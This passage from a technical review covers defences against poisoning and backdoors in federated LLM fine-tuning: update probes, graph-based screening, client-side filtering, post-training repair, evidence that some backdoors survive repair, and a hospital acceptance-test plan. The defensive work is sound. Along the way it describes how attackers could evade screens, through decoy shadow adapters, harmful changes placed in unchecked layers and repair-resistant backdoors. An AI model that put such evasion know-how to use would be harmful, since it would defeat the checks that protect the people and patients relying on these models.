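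Ye and colleagues also compared updates in round 100, the last of the run, whereas the probe is trained on the first ten rounds and its precision on ordinary updates declines as the shared model changes. The published plot showing two separate groups of updates also depends on labels, because one of the methods used to draw it, linear discriminant analysis, finds the directions that best separate the labelled groups.

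To train the probe, the server simulates a run in which half the clients are malicious. For each simulated update, it takes the changes in all the LoRA $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, joins them into one long vector $x$ and divides $x$ by its length. The probability that the update is malicious is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(a^{\top}\frac{x}{\|x\|} + c\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

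where training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. During the real run, the probe flags an update if $s$ is at least 0.8.

The server turns these results into a trust value $v_i$ between 0 and 1 for each client and uses it in the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i\in S} \frac{d_i v_i}{\sum_{j\in S} d_j v_j}\,u_i.$$

If the average trust value in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round. Without this rule, a round with only malicious clients could still change the model, because dividing by the sum of the weights would cancel out their low trust values.

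*Safe-FedLLM* tests three versions of the screening. One applies the probe after every local training step, and another applies it only to the final update. Both stop revising the trust values after round 20, because the probe becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. In the third, each client also trains a second "shadow" adapter that is used only for inspection. The server never adds this adapter to the shared model, so its updates are less affected by changes in that model.

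If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the shadow adapter's training steps, the client's trust value is $(1-\rho)^7$. This is 0.48 when a tenth of the steps are flagged and 0.008 when half are. If the server draws one honest client with no flagged steps and two malicious clients with every step flagged, their trust values are 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1/3, so the round goes ahead, and only the honest update contributes to the averaged update.

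The table gives the MD-Judge safety score when three of ten clients trained on BeaverTails data and the others on LMSYS-Chat.

| Defence | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| None | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Best of the seven older rules | 20.58 | 67.12 |
| Probe on every step | 76.35 | 58.46 |
| Probe on the final update | 65.96 | 56.73 |
| Probe on a shadow adapter | 77.12 | 96.92 |

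On both models, the shadow version restored the score to its no-attack level. The other two versions worked well on Llama3.1-8B but did worse than DnC on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest, because it evaluates each update separately. When half the clients were malicious, the shadow version still scored 75.38 on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 7.69 for plain averaging.

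The shadow version flagged at least 99% of malicious updates and less than 1% of honest ones on Llama3.1-8B. The probe flagged every malicious update when applied to the final update, but it also flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest ones, depending on the data and the number of attackers. When two of ten clients were malicious, up to 30% of the flagged updates were honest, so an operator shouldn't expel a client because of a single flag.

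### Where the probe could fail

The probe works only if clients start from the same random LoRA values as in the simulation, because the starting $A$ affects how a given text changes $B$. An operator can ensure this by sending every client the simulation's starting $A$. The probe also transfers poorly between base models, so the operator has to run a new simulation for each one. This takes time but doesn't prevent the method from working, because the operator knows the base model in advance.

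A more serious limit is that the researchers tested the probe only on familiar attacks. Its training examples came from the same four public datasets as the clients' data, although none were records that the clients used. The researchers didn't test it on backdoors, refusal poisoning or harmful answers from an unfamiliar source. They also didn't test it on honest clients with unusual data, such as a hospital's own notes, so the number of false alarms in a real run is unknown.

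The version with the best results also relies on the client to cooperate, because each client trains its own shadow adapter. A malicious client could train that adapter on ordinary conversations and the real one on harmful answers. The shadow version should work against an outsider who tampers with an honest client's data, but not against a client that controls its software. The shadow version also doubles the memory needed for training, from 20.6 to 41.2 GB in the tests, though it added only five minutes to a run of about two and a half hours.

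Checking the update that the server will average is harder to evade, but this version of the probe checks only the first layer. A client could train that layer on ordinary data and put the harmful changes in later layers. This evasion is plausible because Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline attacker planted a backdoor from middle layers alone, although nobody has tested it against the probe. The probe also cannot detect scaling, because it divides $x$ by its length, so the server still needs a separate limit on the length of each update.

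### Looking for clients that agree too much

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a screen for backdoors that needs no labelled attacks. It assumes that malicious clients can be detected by the similarity of their updates, because they all train towards the same backdoor, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. Most rules instead treat an update as suspicious if it lies far from the others.

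In each round, the server calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which measures how closely their directions agree. It links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to all the others. The server then uses a clustering algorithm to look for a group of clients with similar numbers that includes more than half of all clients, and rejects the clients outside that group.

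In one round with ten clients, each of the four malicious clients had links to the other three, while the six honest clients had none. A rule that compares updates directly might have mistaken the four similar updates for the honest ones. FedGraph grouped the six honest clients together because they all lacked links.

Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on three models with about 7 billion weights. All ten clients took part in every round. Up to four were malicious, poisoning half of their data and multiplying their updates by 1.2. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the triggers and models.

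| Attacker's goal | Plain averaging (%) | FedGraph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting answers | 7–92 | 0–4 |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 21–91 | 0–18 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 28–57 | 0–21 |
| Wrong sentiment labels | 51–76 | 29–50 |

In the detection test with insulting answers and a Llama model, FedGraph rejected 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught between 8% and 31% of the malicious updates, and FreqFed between 1% and 45%. FreqFed's low detection rates conflict with Zhao, Hu and Liu's results, in which it kept backdoors near zero when fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. The malicious clients in the FedGraph tests held a larger share of poisoned data, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

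Attack success under FedGraph was above 10% in five of the 45 results for the first three goals and in all 15 for sentiment labels, although the abstract claims that FedGraph consistently keeps it below 10%. The sentiment results may look worse than they are, because the model gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger as with it. Many of the answers counted as successful attacks are therefore probably ordinary answers rather than the effect of a working backdoor.

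The harmful-request test measures safety removal more than backdoors. With plain averaging, the Llama model answered 40% to 47% of harmful requests without any trigger, almost as many as with one. FedGraph cut this rate to 1% or less. But the honest clients in this test trained on refusals of harmful requests, so their updates opposed the malicious ones. Clients training on medical questions would not provide that contrast.

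A single attacker is harder to detect because no other malicious update resembles its own. FedGraph detected a lone malicious client only 30% to 40% of the time and wrongly rejected 8% to 14% of the honest updates. Even so, the backdoor succeeded no more than about 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that lone attackers are weak, since their average success rate without a defence was only about 10%, but one of the five attacks reached 37%. With three attackers, FedGraph detected only 17% of the malicious updates for one trigger, and that attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than with plain averaging.

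The tests also provide little evidence about clients with different kinds of work, because the honest datasets differed only in the length of their texts. When these differences were greatest, detection fell from 95.5% to 85%. Two honest hospitals that use the same note templates might resemble each other as closely as two attackers do, and would then stand out if the other hospitals' notes varied more.

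The quality of the trained models is another reason for caution. Perplexity was about 353 with FedGraph and over 250,000 with plain averaging, whereas Dong and colleagues' attacked models stayed between 5 and 70. These figures were measured on different texts, so they aren't directly comparable, but even the defended model may have been poor at predicting text. Strong differential privacy, at $\varepsilon = 3$, stopped every backdoor in these tests, but the resulting model wrote gibberish.

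Attackers can also adapt to screening. In a small test in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two of six clients sent malicious updates that imitated the pattern of honest ones. These updates passed a similarity filter in every round, and the attack reached a 60% success rate on a text classifier.

### Screening when the server can't see the updates

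All of these methods need the individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. Suppose three clients send 1, 1 and 1 for one weight in one round, and 5, −1 and −1 in another. The sum is 3 both times, so the server can't tell the rounds apart, although the median is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The information that Krum, the probe and FedGraph need can't be recovered from the sum either.

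Noise added for privacy also makes it harder to screen updates by distance. Suppose ten hospitals each clip their updates to a maximum length of $C$ and share the task of adding noise for client-level differential privacy with $\sigma = 1$. For a single adapter with 65,536 weights, each hospital's noise has a length of about $81C$, so the distances between noisy updates are almost entirely due to noise. Along any one fixed direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only about $0.32C$, so a probe that checks a direction known in advance might still work if the malicious shift is large enough.

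One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, apply secure aggregation within each group and let the server compare the group sums. Ten hospitals in five pairs give five sums, the minimum Krum needs to tolerate one bad pair. But if three hospitals are malicious and the pairs are random, there is a two-thirds chance that they fall into different pairs and corrupt three of the five sums. Pairs also provide little privacy, since a hospital that colludes with the server exposes its partner's update.

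Grouping works better in larger federations. A hundred clients in groups of ten give ten sums, and Krum can tolerate three bad sums. Larger groups give each client more privacy, but they also make attackers harder to detect, because one malicious update in a group of ten shifts the group's average by only a tenth as much as it would alone. The server also has to reject a whole group to remove one malicious client.

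A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its hidden update has length at most $C$, without revealing anything else about it. In an equally weighted average of ten clients, no client can move the model by more than $C/10$ in a round. This limits model replacement, but it doesn't stop safety removal, because a client that trains normally on harmful answers sends an update of normal length. The proofs take more work as the number of trained weights grows, so they are more practical for adapters than for whole models.

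A proof could in principle cover the probe's score too, because the score is mainly a weighted sum of the update's entries. But if clients need the probe's weights to build the proof, an attacker can use the same weights to train an update that passes.

Trusted hardware avoids most of these trade-offs if the clients trust the processor, because the protected program can run any of the screens described here and release only the average. The program should also hide its list of rejected clients from the operator where possible, because a rejection can reveal that a hospital's records are unusual.

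Hospitals without such hardware have to decide whether they worry more about the operator or one another. If they trust the operator and a contract binds it, they can let it see the adapters, include all ten hospitals in every round and screen the updates. If they trust one another more than the operator, they can keep secure aggregation and look for signs of an attack in the averaged model.

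## Cleaning data, repairing the model and testing it before release

Some bad updates get past screening, and under secure aggregation the server can't screen individual updates at all. Clients can still clean their data before training on it, and the server can repair the averaged model after the last round without seeing individual updates. Both safeguards reduce the damage from harmful training examples, but neither reliably removes a backdoor, so clients also need to test the finished model before using it.

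### Filtering on the client

Honest clients can hold harmful text without knowing it, for example in old chat logs or pages copied from the web. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each client a small classifier that checks every prompt before training. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights, is too large for most phones, so they trained MobileBERT, a model with 25 million weights, to imitate its judgements.

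The clients in this system train by direct preference optimisation, in which each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. If $P$ is the model in training and $P_0$ a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

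where the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. When the classifier flags a prompt, the client keeps the example but changes it. A standard refusal becomes the preferred response, and the original response becomes the rejected one.

In the main test, ten clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 rounds, with two taking part in each round. About 40% of their 16,000 examples were harmful. The XSTest benchmark pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar, so it also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

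| Measure | Before training (%) | No filter (%) | With filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AdvBench | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Attack success with automatically refined prompts | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered in full | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Most of the benefit came from replacing the flagged responses. When clients discarded flagged examples instead, attack success on AdvBench was 25.6%, not far below the 30.8% without a filter. Discarding removes harmful examples but gives the model no refusals to learn from. The filter also worked on a version of the model without safety training, where attack success was 62.8% before federated training, 58.7% after unfiltered training and 15.8% after training with the filter.

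The model's general knowledge hardly suffered, but its truthfulness recovered only partly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on harmful data without a filter, and 38.9% after training on harmful data with the filter. The abstract describes the filtered model's safety as comparable to centralised baselines, but the results tables include no centrally trained model.

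The classifier checks only the prompt, so it would let through a false or harmful response to an innocent question. It would probably also miss most of the backdoors planted through honest clients' data in the experiments described earlier, because those attacks poisoned ordinary factual questions. In a hospital, it could also flag legitimate questions about overdoses or self-harm. The client would then train the model to refuse them, so staff should read a sample of the flagged examples before training starts.

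A malicious client can skip the filter. The extra refusals in honest clients' data might offset some of the malicious client's harmful answers, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested only clients that did not know their data was bad.

### Repairing the averaged model

The server can repair the model without knowing which client damaged it. After the last round, Ye and colleagues trained the averaged adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. These paired harmful instructions with safe responses and, to keep the model useful, ordinary instructions with helpful responses.

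They compared three sources, which they call levels, for these examples. At level 1, the server samples an existing dataset. At level 2, another language model writes the instructions and the responses. At level 3, the damaged model writes them itself, with a reminder to respond safely whenever an instruction is harmful. The table gives the share of AdvBench responses that MD-Judge rated safe.

| Honest data, malicious data | No attack | Attacked | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
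|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 66.15 | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| WildChat, generated | 43.27 | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

Levels 2 and 3 made the model safer than it would have been without an attack, while level 1 never restored it to that point. In level 3, the damaged model could still write safe responses when reminded, which fits the view that the attack changes when the model refuses but leaves its ability to refuse largely intact.

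However, level 3 lowered the helpfulness score from 4.14 to 3.73 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, while level 2 raised it slightly to 4.23. With WildChat data, level 2 lowered helpfulness by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Repair affected the safety score much more than the choice of aggregation rule did. After level 2 repair, the score was between 82 and 88 whether the server had used plain averaging or any of six robust rules. Level 2 repair also raised the score in the WildChat run, which nobody had attacked, from 43.27 to 74.62. An operator can therefore repair every run without first deciding whether an attack took place. But Ye and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the repaired models may have refused harmless requests more often.

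Li and colleagues found that repair caused a larger drop in performance. In the last four of 14 rounds, only three trusted clients trained the model, using safe conversations. The same safety training had brought attack success below 10% in the study's shorter medical run. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, lost up to 3% on medical questions and up to 20% on mathematics.

The loss of accuracy was small in medicine, the target task, and larger in a skill that the run was not training. The abstract, however, describes a significant sacrifice of accuracy on the target task. A hospital might accept the loss in the other skill, but a consortium that wants a general assistant probably would not.

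The repair data could explain why performance fell by different amounts in the two studies. Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions, whereas the three trusted clients in the other study trained only on safety conversations. No experiment isolates this factor. Still, adding examples of the main task and of other skills to the repair data takes little work, and the operator can check the effect by measuring performance on the main task and those skills before and after repair.

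### Whether repair removes backdoors

Neither study tested a model with a trigger. There is a simple reason to expect repair to work less well on one. A repair example rewards refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and a backdoored model already refuses such requests. If it refuses with probability $p$, the loss for a refusal is $-\ln p$, and its slope in the log-odds of refusal $z$ is

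$$\frac{d}{dz}\bigl[-\ln p\bigr] = -(1-p).$$

Each example gives a push of 0.89 to a model that refuses 11% of the time after safety removal. The push is about 90 times weaker, at 0.01, for a backdoored model that refuses 99% of the time when the trigger is absent.

Repair can still remove a backdoor by accident, because the model handles requests with and without the trigger through many of the same weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that backdoors with short triggers nearly vanished after one round of repair, while those with long triggers survived several. The explanation it reports is that after a short trigger, the signals in the middle layers still mostly reflect the harmful request, so safety training overwrites the path that the backdoor uses.

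The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive repair is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), deliberately planted backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Later tests show that survival depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of repair to several backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. All of the models had been trained centrally.

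| Backdoor | Model | Success before repair (%) | Success after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Long trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 14.4 |
| Released *Sleeper Agents* model | Mistral-7B | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| Designed to survive repair | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 98.1 |

The long-trigger result is much better for the defender than the survey's figures suggest. Those figures come from Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the difference may be due to the models or the repair data.

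Two other methods completely removed the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, which had survived one kind of repair. One trains the model to stay safe when its internal signals shift in ways a trigger might cause, and the other deletes weights that contribute little. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor designed to survive repair still worked more than 96% of the time under each method at its standard settings.

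Longer repair worked on that backdoor too, but it damaged the model. After three passes over the repair data, the attack still succeeded 98.1% of the time, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test had already fallen from 47.2% to 42.3%. After seven passes, the attack success rate was down to 4.3% and accuracy to 38.1%. Operators who don't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tell when to stop the repair.

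There is less evidence from federated models. Ordinary clean training almost removed the clinic advertisement that a dishonest server had planted. Zhu and colleagues suggest this worked because the trigger was an everyday question rather than a rare word, so clean training kept affecting it. But safety training mostly failed to remove the pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted in small steps.

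*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) adapts a removal method to federated models that one malicious client has backdoored. The server fine-tunes the averaged model on a small clean dataset with a changing learning rate, and clips the gradients to keep training stable. Chen and colleagues still describe backdoor defence in federated tuning of language models as an open problem.

An operator that has planted a harmless backdoor in a test run of its own system can also repair the resulting model and count how often the trigger still works. If the trigger still works often, the repair is too weak. A repair that passes this test may still fail against other kinds of backdoor.

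### An acceptance test for ten hospitals

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing every adapter update against a fixed set of prompts covering safety, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and usefulness. It adds that no reliable certificate can show that a safe model remains safe after someone merges an adapter into it, compresses it or fine-tunes it further. Hospitals that train a model together, for example, should therefore test the exact file they will run, after making any such changes.

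The ten hospitals should agree on the tests and pass marks before the first round of training. One of the hospitals may be the attacker, and an attacker who knows the test prompts can train the model to pass. Each hospital can therefore write a tenth of the prompts and keep them secret until training ends, so that a single attacker knows at most a tenth of them in advance.

They should also run the tests before and after repair. If they test only the repaired model, a good result may hide that a member attacked the run.

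The sizes and limits below are a starting point for such a test, not an established standard.

| Test | Size | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 500 prompts | Five points fewer refusals than the reference model |
| Over-refusal by patient group | 20 groups, 150 questions each | One group gets more refusals, and a second set of questions confirms it |
| Trigger search | 2,000 phrases, 20 prompts each | One phrase repeatedly changes the model's behaviour |
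| Extraction of planted strings | 20 invented records per hospital | The model completes any of them exactly |
| Medical accuracy and one unrelated subject | 1,000 questions each | A loss larger than in the rehearsal |

**Refusals.** The hospitals put the same harmful requests to the finished model and the base model. If the base model refuses 96% of 500 prompts and the finished model refuses 91%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the five-point fall is unlikely to be chance. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the same fall could easily be chance. If the base model has had no safety training, it is a poor reference, and the hospitals should instead compare against a model from a rehearsal run with only honest data. Judges should read whole responses, because the backdoor designed to survive repair makes the model begin with a refusal and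 turn harmful later.

**Over-refusal.** This test checks for refusal poisoning. A strong bias shows up within a few questions. If the model refuses 23% of one group's questions, as in the refusal-poisoning experiment with South Asian patients, 12 questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. But with 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The table therefore requires a second set of questions.

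**How many prompts are enough.** Suppose a bad behaviour appears in a fraction $f$ of responses to the kind of prompt that testers use. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is $1-(1-f)^n$. To make this chance at least $c$, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

For $c=95\%$ and small $f$, this is close to $3/f$.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Prompts for a 95% chance | Prompts for a 99% chance |
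|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing requires more prompts if the judge misses some bad responses. If the judge recognises only 80% of them, detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 100 responses takes 373 prompts instead of 299.

The calculation can't rule out a backdoor, because $f$ is the frequency among the testers' prompts and the attacker chooses a trigger that those prompts are unlikely to contain. If 30,000 ordinary prompts all get good responses, the hospitals can be fairly confident that ordinary users will meet the bad behaviour less than once in 10,000 prompts, but someone who knows the trigger could still produce it every time.

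Trying every possible trigger is not practical either. Suppose the trigger is two particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 100 million such pairs, and a prompt of 100 words contains 99 of them. Covering half the pairs would take over 500,000 prompts, even if no pair appeared twice. Covering half of all three-word sequences would take about 5 billion. These figures apply only if the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, and they leave out triggers based on topic or writing style.

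**Trigger search.** A search can still find a trigger that was carelessly chosen or is easy to guess. Each hospital can propose phrases common in its own records, such as template headings, drug brands and clinic names. Testers add each phrase to the same 20 prompts, some harmless and some harmful, and look for a consistent change in the responses.

Testers can sometimes activate a backdoor with an input that only resembles its trigger. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the question that triggered the clinic advertisement, the backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted usually did not activate on inputs similar to the trigger, so failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence that the model has none.

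Comparing the finished model with the base model helps only if the backdoor came from the federated run. If the base model's supplier planted it, both models respond to the trigger in the same way.

The hospitals can also watch for triggers after release, although current detectors are erratic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested one that flags a prompt if it changes the model's responses in an unusual way. It caught 98% of triggered prompts to the *Sleeper Agents* model with one set of probe questions, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but none with another set.

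**Planted strings.** Before training, each hospital adds 20 invented patient records to its data, each with a random nine-digit number. Ten of the records appear once and ten appear ten times, since repeated text is easier to extract. The chance of guessing such a number is one in a billion, so an exact completion shows that the model memorised it. Using invented records avoids the problem that the base model may have seen real ones before.

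A more sensitive test compares the probability the model gives each planted number with those it gives 999 unused random numbers. Without memorisation, a planted number has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. In a test of 200 planted numbers, three or more would rank first by chance about once in 900 tests.

If the model completes none of the 100 numbers that appeared once, the extraction rate for similar records is probably below 3%. Real records may be easier or harder to memorise than random digits, and an attacker may use better prompts than the testers did.

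**Rollback.** The server should save the shared adapter after every round. The adapter that Li and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B has 40 million weights, or about 80 MB at 16 bits per weight, so 100 rounds need only 8 GB. If the finished model fails a test, the hospitals can run the same test on the saved adapters to find when the fault appeared. Testing the middle round first and then repeatedly halving the interval takes about seven tests for 100 rounds, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

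The last adapter that passes may still contain a backdoor, because one that grows in small steps can be present but too weak to detect. The hospitals should therefore go back to an earlier adapter and retrain without the client they suspect. Finding that client is easier if the server also kept the individual updates, which it can't do under secure aggregation. If the attacker took part from the first round, there may be no clean adapter, and the hospitals would have to start again from the base model.
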